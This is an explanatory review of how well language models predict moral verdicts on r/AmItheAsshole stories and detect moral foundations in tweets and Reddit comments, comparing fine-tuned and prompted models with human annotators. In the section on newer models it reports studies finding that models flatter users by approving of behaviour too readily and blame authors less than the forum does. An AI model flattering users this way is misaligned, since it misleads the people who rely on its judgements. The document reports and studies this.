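Researchers can answer part of the objection from verdicts alone if they choose the items well. They can change a morally relevant detail, which should sometimes change the verdict. Delphi did well on this kind of test with its 259 situations. They can also change a name, which should not affect the verdict, but BERT-base failed this test when Lauren became Ruth. Neither test requires knowing what happens inside the model. For some purposes, such as estimating how many posts on a forum describe behaviour that its users would condemn,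 researchers need only accurate verdicts, whatever the reasons behind them.

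## Verdicts on long personal stories

In the Scruples study, fine-tuned models came close to human performance when comparing two short actions but fell far short of it when judging a full story. Lourie and colleagues took both kinds of text from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. The stories date from November 2018 to April 2019 and received 626,714 votes in total. For the action pairs, the researchers turned story titles into phrases such as "not offering to pick up my friend" and paired them at random. Crowd workers then chose the less ethical action in each pair.

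These are the test results. Lower is better for cross-entropy.

| | Stories: macro F1 | Stories: cross-entropy | Pairs: macro F1 | Pairs: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on short word or character sequences | 0.192 | 1.609 | 0.643 | 0.660 |
| BERT-large | 0.216 | 1.086 | 0.720 | 0.606 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.305 | 1.046 | 0.746 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa-large, Dirichlet-multinomial loss | 0.302 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
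| People | 0.490 | – | 0.804 | – |
| Estimated oracle | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

The best model's macro F1 is 0.185 lower than the human score on the stories, but only 0.021 lower on the pairs. People have no cross-entropy score because it is hard to get them to predict how a whole community will vote.

The cross-entropy gaps to the oracle are 0.288 for the stories and 0.068 for the pairs, but these aren't directly comparable because the stories have five possible labels and the pairs have two. A program that ignores the text and always predicts the overall vote shares provides a baseline for each task, with a cross-entropy of about 1.13 on the stories and 0.69 on the pairs. The best model closes about a quarter of the gap between this baseline and the oracle on the stories, and about two thirds on the pairs.

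### Where the human scores come from

Lourie and colleagues collected five extra labels for each test pair to estimate human performance. They don't say whether they scored the extra workers individually or as a panel, and a panel would score higher.

The published human score of 0.804 may come from a panel of five workers rather than one person. Suppose the share of people who choose the first action is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The oracle's cross-entropy would then be 0.500, and the oracle would match the majority of five workers on 84% of pairs. Both figures are very close to the published ones. Under the same assumption, one more worker would match that majority on 71% of pairs, and the majority of five more workers would match it on 78%, which is much closer to the published human score. If that score does come from a panel, RoBERTa's 0.783 is about as good as a panel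 of five and clearly better than one person.

Neither the main text nor the appendices explain how the researchers measured the human score for the stories. They may have compared single commenters with the majority, which would help explain why people are so much further below the oracle on the stories. If they used a panel instead, a single commenter would probably score below 0.490, and the model would trail an individual by less than it appears to.

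### Why the stories are harder

Disagreement between people doesn't seem to be the main reason, because people disagree nearly as much about the pairs as about the stories. Under the assumption above, two workers agree on about 67% of pairs, a kappa of 0.33. For the stories, the published vote shares and the oracle's cross-entropy imply that two commenters agree about 57% of the time, with about 40% expected by chance, a kappa of roughly 0.29.

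The uneven sizes of the five classes explain part of the difference. In the development set (the stories used for choosing settings), 54.4% of votes blame the other person, 29.8% the author, 4.8% everybody and 8.9% nobody, and 2.1% are requests for more information. A model that was perfect on the two common classes but never predicted the other three would have a macro F1 of 0.40, so people must get some of the rare classes right to reach 0.490. But the models are also far from the oracle on cross-entropy, which gives the rare classes little weight.

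Single words are also much more useful for classifying the pairs than the stories. Workers judged 92 actions beginning with "ruining" to be the worse of the pair and 18 the better. For "lying", the counts were 132 and 48. Many verbs are less informative, including the most common one, "wanting", which was on the better side less than 60% of the time. Even so, a logistic regression based only on which short sequences appear scores 0.643 on the pairs, where guessing gives about 0.50. On the stories, the same kind of model scores 0.192, no better than drawing labels at random according to their frequency.

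Judging a story also requires more inference. In one, the writer has planned a workout around a single type of gym machine and uses it for 30 to 45 minutes. Five of the nine voters blamed the writer, presumably because others would have to wait, but the writer doesn't mention anyone waiting. The stories average about 410 tokens, and Lourie and colleagues let the models read at most 512, so the models missed the end of many longer ones.

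Lourie and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty may come from understanding complex narratives rather than a lack of basic ethical judgement. That is plausible, but the two tasks differ in text length, number of labels and the question asked, and no experiment changed only one of these. Results on the pairs do show that the models can learn which of two simple actions people consider worse.

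### Training on all the votes

Most classifiers learn only from the majority label, which hides close votes. One author asked about keeping quiet while a friend cheated on his wife. Seven commenters blamed the author and eight blamed the other person, so the majority label is "other", just as it would be if all fifteen had blamed the other person.

Lourie and colleagues compared this standard method with three alternatives. The first trains on soft labels. The second trains on counts, treating each vote as a separate example, so a story with 1,000 votes has 100 times the weight of a story with ten. The third uses a Dirichlet-multinomial loss, which also allows a model to represent uncertainty about the split.

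With ordinary softmax, a prediction of 0.5 is ambiguous. It can reflect confidence that half of people would choose the label, or complete uncertainty about whether everyone or nobody would. The Dirichlet-multinomial method turns the model's score *z*ₖ for each label into a positive number αₖ = e^*z*ₖ. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the possible vote shares, as in the BEST estimator. The predicted share for a label is αₖ divided by *A*, the sum of all the α's. This equals the softmax value, but a larger *A* indicates more confidence in it.

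The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the actual vote counts:

*P* = [*N*! / ∏ *n*ₖ!] × [Γ(*A*) / Γ(*A* + *N*)] × ∏ [Γ(αₖ + *n*ₖ) / Γ(αₖ)]

Here *n*ₖ is the number of votes for label *k*, *N* is the total, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The first factor doesn't depend on the model, so it has no effect on training.

With two labels and five votes, a model with α's of 1 and 1 and a model with α's of 50 and 50 both predict an even split, but only the second is confident in that prediction.

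| Actual votes | Probability with α's of 1 and 1 | Probability with α's of 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 3% |
| 3 to 2 | 17% | 31% |

The confident model has a lower loss if the votes are split and a much higher one if they are unanimous.

The next table gives RoBERTa-large's results on the development set.

| Training method | Stories: macro F1 | Stories: cross-entropy | Pairs: macro F1 | Pairs: cross-entropy |
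|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.278 | 1.043 | 0.757 | 0.578 |
| Soft label | 0.346 | 1.027 | 0.764 | 0.570 |
| Counts | 0.239 | 1.045 | 0.763 | 0.570 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 0.296 | 1.027 | 0.760 | 0.570 |

Using all the votes lowers cross-entropy, except when RoBERTa is trained on the stories' vote counts. Lourie and colleagues suspect that stories with very many votes dominate the training in that case.

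The pairs also show roughly how much the results vary by chance. Every training pair has the same number of votes, so the soft-label and count methods are equivalent, yet BERT's cross-entropy was 0.594 with one and 0.598 with the other. Soft labels improved on majority labels by more than that difference, by 0.008 to 0.028 across both models and both tasks. The Dirichlet-multinomial loss does no better than soft labels, which are simpler.

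None of these methods closes much of the gap on the stories. Soft labels lower RoBERTa's cross-entropy by 0.016, but the oracle's is still 0.292 lower. The best macro F1, 0.346, is well below the human score of 0.468 on the same development stories.

### A higher score that may come from post length

In *'Am I the Bad One'?*, Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022) report much better results on posts from the same forum. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and Longformer, a model designed for long texts, and reached up to 88% accuracy.

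They instead merged the verdicts into two classes, posts whose author was at fault (alone or with everyone else) and posts whose author was not. They took their labels from the forum's official verdict, which follows the top-voted comment, and did not filter posts by how divided the vote was. The 110,718 posts date from 2020 and 2021, and in 78% of them the official verdict was that the author was not at fault.

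The models were tested on all the posts and on two balanced subsets. The table includes the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 when predictions are unrelated to the labels and 1 when they all match.

| Test posts | Model | Accuracy | MCC | Blamed authors identified | Cleared authors wrongly blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lengths, unbalanced | BERT | 78% | 0.09 | 203 of 6,026 | 174 of 21,654 |
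| "Shorter", balanced | RoBERTa | 81% | 0.64 | 4,029 of 6,078 | 298 of 6,210 |
| "Longer", balanced | RoBERTa | 87% | 0.76 | 4,527 of 6,019 | 63 of 6,027 |
| "Longer", balanced | Longformer | 88% | 0.77 | 4,698 of 6,052 | 140 of 5,994 |

On the unbalanced posts, BERT is hardly better than a program that finds no one at fault. Its macro F1 over the two classes works out at 0.47, which is higher than RoBERTa's 0.305 on Scruples only because there are two classes instead of five.

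The balanced results have a more serious problem. Alhassan and colleagues list a "shorter" subset of posts with 316 to 512 words and a "longer" subset of posts with more than 512, each with 24,000 blamed authors. The whole dataset contains only 24,105 blamed authors, so the two subsets must share nearly all of them. The researchers probably applied the length limits only to posts that cleared the author.

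If so, a model can do well on the "longer" subset from post length alone. All the posts whose authors were cleared have more than 512 words, while about three quarters of those whose authors were blamed are probably shorter, as in the dataset as a whole. A program that blamed the author of every shorter post and cleared the rest would be right about all the cleared authors and about 75% of the blamed ones, for an accuracy of 87.5%. RoBERTa correctly classified 99% of the cleared authors and 75% of the blamed ones.

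Alhassan and colleagues found it counterintuitive that RoBERTa did better on longer posts and suggested that these contain more regular patterns. Leaked length information seems a likelier explanation. Their 87% is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuned models can predict the forum's verdicts. Testing the models on posts of matched length would settle the question.

They also describe human performance on the task as perfect by construction. That is true of the crowd, because its verdict is the label, but a single commenter often disagrees with the crowd.

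### Reddit votes as a measure of agreement

Votes on a forum are a weaker measure of agreement than labels from annotators who work separately, because commenters can see one another's votes, and seeing others' opinions affects moral judgements. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from this forum, showed some of them how its users had voted, and asked them to judge again. Of the people who saw the vote split, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of a control group. The rate was 27.3% for those who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority.

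This is good evidence that visible votes can push people towards the majority, though it doesn't show how often that happens on the forum. Participants gave a verdict before they saw the votes, while forum users may read the comments first. Some of the 15.9% kept their verdict and only lost confidence.

If commenters copied each other's verdicts, both their agreement and the estimated oracle would be inflated. The human score on the Scruples stories could also be too high if it comes from commenters who had seen other votes, since the models had only the story. Copying may affect the forum's official verdict even more than the comment counts. Chen and colleagues counted comments partly because upvotes tend to go to the verdict already in the lead.

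Commenters also choose which stories to judge, so a different group judges each story. A story about a wedding may attract people with strong views on weddings. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) examined 126,716 verdicts from 18,111 commenters of known age and gender, and found that bias between social groups predicts how people judge. The verdict on a story may therefore depend partly on who replied, which a model can't learn from the story alone. Lourie and colleagues warn that their data represent only this community's norms.

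The author also tells only one side of the story. Models and commenters judge the same account, so this doesn't make the comparison between them unfair. But a vote to clear the author is a judgement of the behaviour as the author describes it, and the other person might describe it very differently.

### Newer models on the same forum

Studies from 2025 and 2026 don't show that the gap has closed. Most of them test prompted models on different posts and with different metrics, so their results can't be compared directly with the human score of 0.490 on Scruples. They show that many of these models still differ systematically from the forum's verdicts.

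The clearest difference is that the models are more lenient. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave 13 prompted models 847 posts from the forum. The forum blamed the post's author in 53.6% of them, while the models did so in 39.6% on average, so the average model must have disagreed with the forum on at least 14% of posts. The gap ranged from two percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 39 for Nemotron-Nano-9B, a much smaller model. A model with a small gap could still be inaccurate if it blamed the wrong people.

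*ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how models flatter their users, suggests that fine-tuning alone may not be enough to stop models from approving of behaviour too readily.

Gender also affects the models' verdicts. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,270 posts so that the author and the other person were each a man in some versions and a woman in others. At least 70% of forum votes agreed on each original post. The four models, which included GPT-5 mini, blamed the author in only 4% to 25% of cases. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds that the model blamed the author by 2.7 to 9.2, depending on the model. Making the author a woman reduced those odds by 9% to 52%.

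*ELEPHANT* reports a similar pattern in unaltered posts. When the forum blamed the author, models were more likely to agree if the post contained "wife" or "girlfriend". The forum's voters may have the same bias, in which case a model would need to copy it to predict their votes well. Sharma and colleagues asked only models to judge the rewritten posts, so their experiment can't show whether voters share the bias.

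Prompted models' verdicts also depend on how researchers ask for them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 posts from early 2025. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate as asking the same question again. Retelling the story from a different point of view and without the forum's jargon changed 24.3%. Changing the prompt's format, by moving the instructions or asking for the explanation before the verdict, had a larger effect, and the models gave the same verdict only 67.6% of the time (a kappa of 0.55).

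*ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compared prompting methods on Scruples and other datasets, and found that including examples with brief reasoning in the prompt improved accuracy on Scruples the most. A single accuracy figure for a prompted model therefore depends partly on the prompt.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the closest newer test to the cross-entropy comparison in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from late 2024, with an average of 32 human verdicts each, and asked each model for the same number of verdicts. They then measured the difference between people and models in the share of verdicts that the behaviour was acceptable. The average difference was 0.25 for the best single models, which were from OpenAI, and 0.22 for a panel of different models. Where people were almost evenly divided, the difference rose to 0.34 for the OpenAI models, which often gave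 the same answer nearly every time.

These results are poor. Russo and colleagues report that the dilemmas were spread almost evenly from a 50% majority to full agreement, so the average majority was about 75%. A program that always predicted an even split would therefore also be off by about 0.25. The best single model did no better on average, although it did well when people mostly agreed. Russo and colleagues also report that prompting models with sets of values sampled from people's own explanations improved alignment by 64.3%, which suggests that the models can predict more than their default answers show.

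All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Running those models on the Scruples stories wouldn't fully settle the question, because the posts and their verdicts have been online since 2019 and may be in the training data. Even after Russo and colleagues had their newer posts rewritten to hide the source, GPT-4o-mini identified 92.8% of them as coming from the forum at least once in three tries. A model can recognise the forum without remembering the verdict, but a fair test would still need stories posted after the model's training ended.

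## Detecting moral values in social media posts

Models that detect moral foundations are usually trained on tweets and comments of a few dozen words, labelled by a few trained annotators instead of a crowd of voters. Annotators agree on many labels only modestly more often than they would by chance. Fine-tuned models do best on the labels with higher agreement, and they are much less accurate on posts from sources outside their training data.

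### How annotators labelled the tweets and comments

Hoover and colleagues collected tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and hate speech and offensive language. Moral language is rare in random tweets, even on these topics, so they used a program to score how close each tweet's wording was to a few seed words for each virtue and vice. For each topic, they took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of the ten virtues and vices, plus 500 with scores near zero.

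The corpus is unusually rich in moral language, with only about 47% of its tweets having "nonmoral" as a majority label. A classifier's flags would be less reliable on ordinary tweets, where moral language is rarer. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of the tweets that express care and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Three quarters of its flags are correct if 20% of tweets express care, but only about one in five are correct if 2% do.

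Annotators had to decide first whether a tweet had any moral content, then which foundation fitted best, and then whether others also applied. The coding guide listed anchor words, such as "equal" and "justice" for fairness, "solidarity" for loyalty, and "sacred" for purity. Annotators were supposed to rely on the wording and guess at the writer's intentions only with strong grounds. They were not supposed to treat an obvious idiom, such as wanting to murder a dog because it is so cute, as a real threat of harm.

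Other cases have no clear answer. A secular liberal who calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible" might mean that women are losing their rights (fairness), while a conservative Christian who says the same might mean that abortion is a desecration (purity). Hoover and colleagues also tried asking for the main foundation in a text, and annotators agreed far less on that than on whether a foundation was present. In the early stages, annotators discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels, which probably makes the published agreement slightly too high.

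The Reddit corpus contains comments from 12 forums on US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. Its annotators divided fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they deserve), and labelled moral comments that fitted no foundation "thin morality". They did not separate virtues from vices. Skorski and Landowska count six annotators, but Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) list 27 in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*. Nguyen and colleagues also list 854 annotators for the tweets and 13 for the eMFD news articles, but they probably swapped the two figures.

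### Published agreement for each foundation

Skorski and Landowska merged each virtue with its vice and calculated PABAK for both corpora. The table shows their results alongside Nguyen and colleagues' figures for the share of texts that at least one annotator marked.

| | Twitter: marked by anyone | Twitter: PABAK | Twitter: lowest possible | Reddit: marked by anyone | Reddit: PABAK | Reddit: lowest possible |
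|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 40.6% | 0.71 | 0.46 | 26.5% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fairness | 35.9% | 0.63 | 0.52 | 29.5% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 31.1% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 11.1% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Authority | 33.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 19.2% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Sanctity | 22.3% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 9.8% | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The "lowest possible" columns show what PABAK would be if annotators disagreed about every text that anyone marked. When three annotators split on a text, two of the three pairs of annotators disagree. If *s* is the share of texts with at least one mark, at most 2*s*/3 of all pairs disagree, so PABAK is at least 1 − 4*s*/3.

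In the Reddit comments, the rarer a foundation is, the higher its PABAK. Sanctity has a higher PABAK than care mainly because fewer comments have that label, which doesn't make it easier to predict. GPT-4 did much worse on purity (another name for sanctity) than on care in tests by Rathje and colleagues.

Four of the ten PABAKs are lower than is possible for ordinary agreement averaged over texts, so Skorski and Landowska must have calculated them another way. They may have given every pair of annotators equal weight, however few texts both had annotated. The differences between foundations are therefore uncertain, especially on Twitter.

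Hoover and colleagues published both kappa and PABAK for each virtue and vice on each topic. Their hate-speech tweets are an extreme example of rare labels with high PABAK but low kappa. PABAK was 0.94 for fairness and 0.88 for cheating, while kappa was 0.03 and 0.16. The best F1 from their four kinds of classifier was 0.03 on the foundation that merges these two labels.

The authority labels on the same tweets had a different problem. PABAK was 0.57 and kappa was −0.10, slightly worse than chance. Nearly all of these tweets had three annotators, so the PABAK implies that annotators split on about 32% of them, or 1,600 tweets. Only 29 tweets had a majority for authority, so on almost all of the split tweets, just one of the three annotators must have marked it. An inclusive label counts each of those tweets as a positive example.

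### Results for fine-tuned models

The first classifiers for the Twitter corpus were older than BERT. Hoover and colleagues' most accurate classifier was usually a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a text one word at a time. The Reddit corpus came with a fine-tuned BERT model as a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa to make Mformer, and Preniqi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to make MoralBERT.

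Where a cell has two scores, the first is for the virtue and the second for the vice.

| Model | Texts | Reference label | Test data | Metric | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Twitter | At least 50% | 10-fold | F1 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| MoralBERT (BERT-base)* | Twitter, Reddit, Facebook | At least 50% | 20% | F1 | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.57, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.23 |
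| MoralBERT, adversarial* | Same | At least 50% | 20% | F1 | 0.50, 0.56 | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.64, 0.40 | 0.39, 0.37 | 0.49, 0.25 |
| Mformer (RoBERTa-base) | Twitter, Reddit, news | Inclusive | 10% | AUC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, 2026 | Twitter | Individual labels | 5-fold | Macro F1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Only the two starred rows are directly comparable. Mformer's much higher scores are AUCs, while MoralBERT's are F1 scores. The 2026 macro F1 scores average over virtue, vice and the easy "absent" class. The LSTM scores higher than MoralBERT on care and fairness, but it only had to detect each foundation in tweets, with virtue and vice merged, while MoralBERT had to detect each virtue and vice separately on three platforms.

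The Reddit annotators didn't separate virtues from vices, so for MoralBERT, Preniqi and colleagues sorted the comments into the two groups with VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is. The model's score on those comments therefore partly measures how well it predicts VADER's ratings.

Nguyen and colleagues chose not to label virtues and vices separately, arguing that people in different cultures may see the same trait as either and that asking annotators to choose adds noise. Their model, Mformer, consists of five classifiers, one for each moral foundation. A single model that predicted all five had an AUC 10.7% to 19.3% lower. Preniqi and colleagues also got significantly weaker results when one model predicted every label.

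Mformer clearly outperformed simpler methods. A logistic regression that used sentence vectors from a pretrained model reached an AUC of 0.76 to 0.81. Comparing averaged word vectors with seed words for each moral foundation gave 0.51 to 0.59, barely better than guessing.

Some of Mformer's AUC may come from recognising the type of text. At least one annotator marked loyalty in 31.1% of tweets but only 11.1% of Reddit comments. A classifier given only the source of each text (Twitter, Reddit or the news) would have an AUC of about 0.60 on loyalty. Differences between topics on Twitter could raise Mformer's AUC in the same way.

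Scores also vary by source. Mformer did best on tweets, with an AUC of 0.91 on authority and 0.90 on fairness, and worst on news sentences, where all five scores were between 0.71 and 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the labelling method lowered the news scores, because they split the articles into sentences only after the annotators had highlighted passages.

The 0.91 for authority is surprising, because authority has the lowest PABAK on Twitter. The inclusive labels for authority contain the roughly 1,600 hate-speech tweets that a single annotator marked. If that annotator marked tweets consistently, the model could learn the pattern and score well by reproducing judgements that the other annotators rejected. Scoring Mformer separately on each topic would show whether this happened.

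In 2026, Ren and colleagues still described fine-tuned BERT as the state of the art for classifying moral values. Their standard version has an average macro F1 of 0.626 across the five foundations. The average rises to 0.728 when the model also learns how each annotator labels and is given the identity of the annotator whose label it is predicting. These are the strongest recent figures for individual labels on the Twitter corpus, but the model is not necessarily better than Mformer or MoralBERT, which had different targets.

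### Do higher agreement and higher scores go together?

How the model compares with human annotators depends on how agreement is measured. The next table averages the agreement figures from Hoover and colleagues over the seven topics, weighting each topic equally, and compares them with the standard BERT model from Ren and colleagues. Hoover and colleagues also give figures for the whole corpus, but these match the Hurricane Sandy figures in every row. This must be a copying error, because the whole-corpus PABAK for care, 0.63, is lower than the figure for every topic except Hurricane Sandy.

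| Label | PABAK | Kappa | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Cheating | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Care | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Harm | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Authority | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Degradation | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Betrayal | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Subversion | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Purity | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Labels with a higher kappa tend to have higher F1 scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.75. The five labels with a kappa of at least 0.29 have F1 scores of at least 0.53, and the others have F1 scores of at most 0.41. The rank correlation between PABAK and F1 is −0.41, and purity has both the highest PABAK and the lowest F1. MoralBERT's scores show a similar pattern on the six topics in its training data, with rank correlations of 0.78 for kappa and −0.55 for PABAK.

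Liscio and colleagues also analysed how annotator agreement relates to model performance in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (2022). According to Ren and colleagues, the study recommends models that take account of disagreement between annotators.

The correlation with kappa doesn't prove that disagreement between annotators causes the low scores. Rare labels give a model fewer examples to learn from, and they tend to have both lower kappa and lower F1. Care and fairness are the most common foundations in the Twitter annotations, at about 20% and 19%, and purity is the rarest, at 9%. Authority and loyalty are a better comparison because they are almost equally common (14.4% and 13.6%). Authority has a lower macro F1 than loyalty (0.57 compared with 0.62), and its virtue label also has a lower kappa. This is only one pair, but it suggests that agreement matters independently of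 frequency.

The frequency of moral tweets can also hide the effect of annotator agreement in comparisons between topics. Annotators agreed most about which tweets were nonmoral in the Baltimore set, with a kappa of 0.57, but the LSTM's F1 for detecting any moral content there was 0.69. For Hurricane Sandy, the kappa was 0.33 and the F1 was 0.86. About 80% of the Sandy tweets are moral, so a program that labelled every tweet moral would have an F1 of roughly 0.89.

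The kappas also allow a rough comparison between BERT and the annotators. If two annotators each flag a share *p* of tweets, the F1 between them is

κ + *p*(1 − κ)

This gives an F1 of roughly 0.23 to 0.41 for the ten labels. BERT scores at least 0.1 higher on every label. It is evaluated against one annotator's label at a time, so its advantage doesn't come from a majority vote.

BERT's advantage is probably smaller than that, because the estimates come from agreement within each topic, while BERT's score pools all seven topics. Knowing the topic helps, since only about 3% of All Lives Matter tweets have degradation as a majority label, compared with about 14% of Sandy tweets. Different groups of annotators also worked on different topics, so BERT could use the topic to predict how readily the annotators would mark a value. Still, a model that predicts the more popular answer should have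 some advantage.

### New topics and platforms

Researchers often want to use these models on posts unlike those in the training data. To test this, Preniqi and colleagues trained MoralBERT on tweets and Reddit comments and evaluated it on 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination. Nine researchers familiar with moral foundations theory had labelled the posts, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.32.

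| Average F1 over ten labels | Mixed test set, same sources as training | Facebook posts, new source |
|---|---|---|
| MoralBERT | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MoralBERT, adversarial | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| A program that marks every label on every post | 0.10 | 0.16 |

MoralBERT's F1 falls by half on the Facebook posts, and the last row, calculated from the label counts, shows that the decline is worse than this suggests. Moral labels are more common in those posts, which makes a given F1 easier to reach. MoralBERT's lead over a program that assigns every label to every post shrinks from 0.35 to 0.06.

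Only part of the drop comes from the change of source. GPT-4, which Preniqi and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning, also scored lower on the Facebook posts, at 0.25 instead of 0.31. If the posts were equally hard for both models, their difficulty would explain about a quarter of MoralBERT's drop. This estimate is rough because GPT-4's sample for the mixed test was different.

The Facebook test changes the platform, the topic and the annotators at once, so it can't show which change matters most. Preniqi and colleagues cite a study by Guo and colleagues in which a model trained on the Twitter corpus did much worse on news articles than on tweets about COVID-19 vaccination. This suggests that a new topic on the same platform is easier than a new kind of text, although the news articles were also labelled by a different method. Preniqi and colleagues also cite Liscio and colleagues, who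 found that predictions get worse as the moral language of the training and test data becomes less similar.

Mformer seems to transfer better. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on four other datasets without further training:

| Test data | Size | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of moral violations | 115 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Arguments from debate websites | 320 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Social Chemistry rules of thumb | About 29,000 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
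| Rules of thumb about chatbot answers | About 11,000 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Performance drops little or not at all on the arguments, but it drops clearly on the two large datasets. The violations are easier to classify than most posts because psychologists wrote each one to break a particular moral foundation. Even so, Mformer tended to classify some loyalty violations, such as a head cheerleader booing her own school's team, as authority violations.

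Nguyen and colleagues blame noisy labels for the lower scores on the rules of thumb. For example, Mformer gave "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war" a high score for fairness, but the dataset didn't label it as fairness. Their explanation is reasonable for this sentence, but a few examples can't show how much of the drop comes from bad labels.

The contrast with MoralBERT partly reflects the choice of metric. A model can rank new texts well and still flag far too many or too few of them, which lowers F1 but not AUC. MoralBERT's scores on the Facebook posts imply that it flagged about 500 of the 1,509 for betrayal, when only 38 had that label. Mformer might make similar mistakes with a fixed threshold. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to posts and comments from r/AmItheAsshole, they avoided this problem by counting each foundation as present in the 20% of texts that scored highest for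 it. This limits the number of flags but assumes that every foundation is equally common.

### Words that change meaning between topics

Classifiers transfer poorly partly because a word can have a moral meaning in one discussion and not in another. Hoover and colleagues give the example of the name "Freddie Gray", which probably has a very different moral significance in tweets about Black Lives Matter than in tweets about All Lives Matter. *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (2023) uses an explainable method to compare the moral language that a classifier learns in each of the seven Twitter topics.

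Some cues carry over between tweets and news. Among Mformer's highest-scoring test texts, "civil disobedience" appears in both the tweet and the news sentence for authority, and "solidarity" appears in both for loyalty. The fairness examples contain "equality" and "justice", and the sanctity examples contain "sacred" and "disgusting". Several of these words are also anchor words in the guide for Twitter annotators. Because the model was most confident about these examples, they are weak evidence of how it handles posts without such obvious vocabulary.

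Fixed word lists have more trouble with context. A 140-word post was classed as being about authority because it contained "refuse" once. A popular list also links "father" to authority and "mother" to care, so ordinary family stories can look like statements about moral values. Nguyen and colleagues didn't find this bias in Mformer.

The choice of method can change what researchers conclude about a community. In r/AmItheAsshole posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness was prominent according to the word list, but only loyalty was prominent according to Mformer.

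### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training tries to make a model rely on cues that work on every platform. In the adversarial version of MoralBERT, Preniqi and colleagues added a second task, guessing which platform a text came from, and trained the model to make that task harder. Training works as follows:

1. BERT turns a text into a vector *e*, and a matrix *W* converts it into a new vector, *h* = *We*.
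2. One classifier uses *h* to predict whether the moral label is present. Another uses *h* to predict the platform.
3. Both classifiers learn from their mistakes in the usual way, by lowering their cross-entropy loss.
4. When the correction from the platform classifier reaches *h*, a gradient reversal layer flips its sign. BERT and *W* therefore change in the direction that makes the platform harder to guess, while the moral classifier's correction still pushes them to keep useful moral information.
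5. Two penalties stop *h* from drifting too far from BERT's original vector. One is the squared distance between *W* and the identity matrix, which would leave *e* unchanged. The other is the squared error when a further matrix tries to reconstruct *e* from *h*.

If a word like "retweet" helps the model only because tweets contain more moral labels, for instance, this process should weaken its influence.

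The method raised average F1 on the Facebook posts only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.24. This recovered about a tenth of the loss, and the standard deviations for individual labels were mostly 0.02 to 0.03. F1 also rose by 0.03 on the mixed test set, where the sources were already familiar, so there is little sign that the method helps with new platforms in particular. Preniqi and colleagues did find larger improvements for some labels, including loyalty and authority on Reddit.

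The method didn't correct the number of posts flagged either. The F1 scores imply that the adversarial version flagged only a few dozen Facebook posts for betrayal, instead of about 500, but found only a few of the 38 that annotators had given that label. For cheating, the number flagged rose from about 250 to more than 700, although only 123 posts had the label. Making texts from different platforms look alike to the model gives it no information about how readily a new group of annotators marks each value.

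Labels from the new source can supply that information. Hoover and colleagues recommend that researchers label some of the posts they are studying and add them to the Twitter corpus for training, which would also teach the model the new topic's vocabulary.

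## How the choice of reference label changes the ranking of models and people

Two 2025 studies by Skórski and Landowska seem to contradict each other. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* concluded that prompted models miss many moral values and do worse than a small fine-tuned model. *Beyond Human Judgment* concluded that prompted models usually detect moral values better than human annotators and miss far fewer of them. Both studies used the Twitter and Reddit corpora and tested Claude Sonnet 4.

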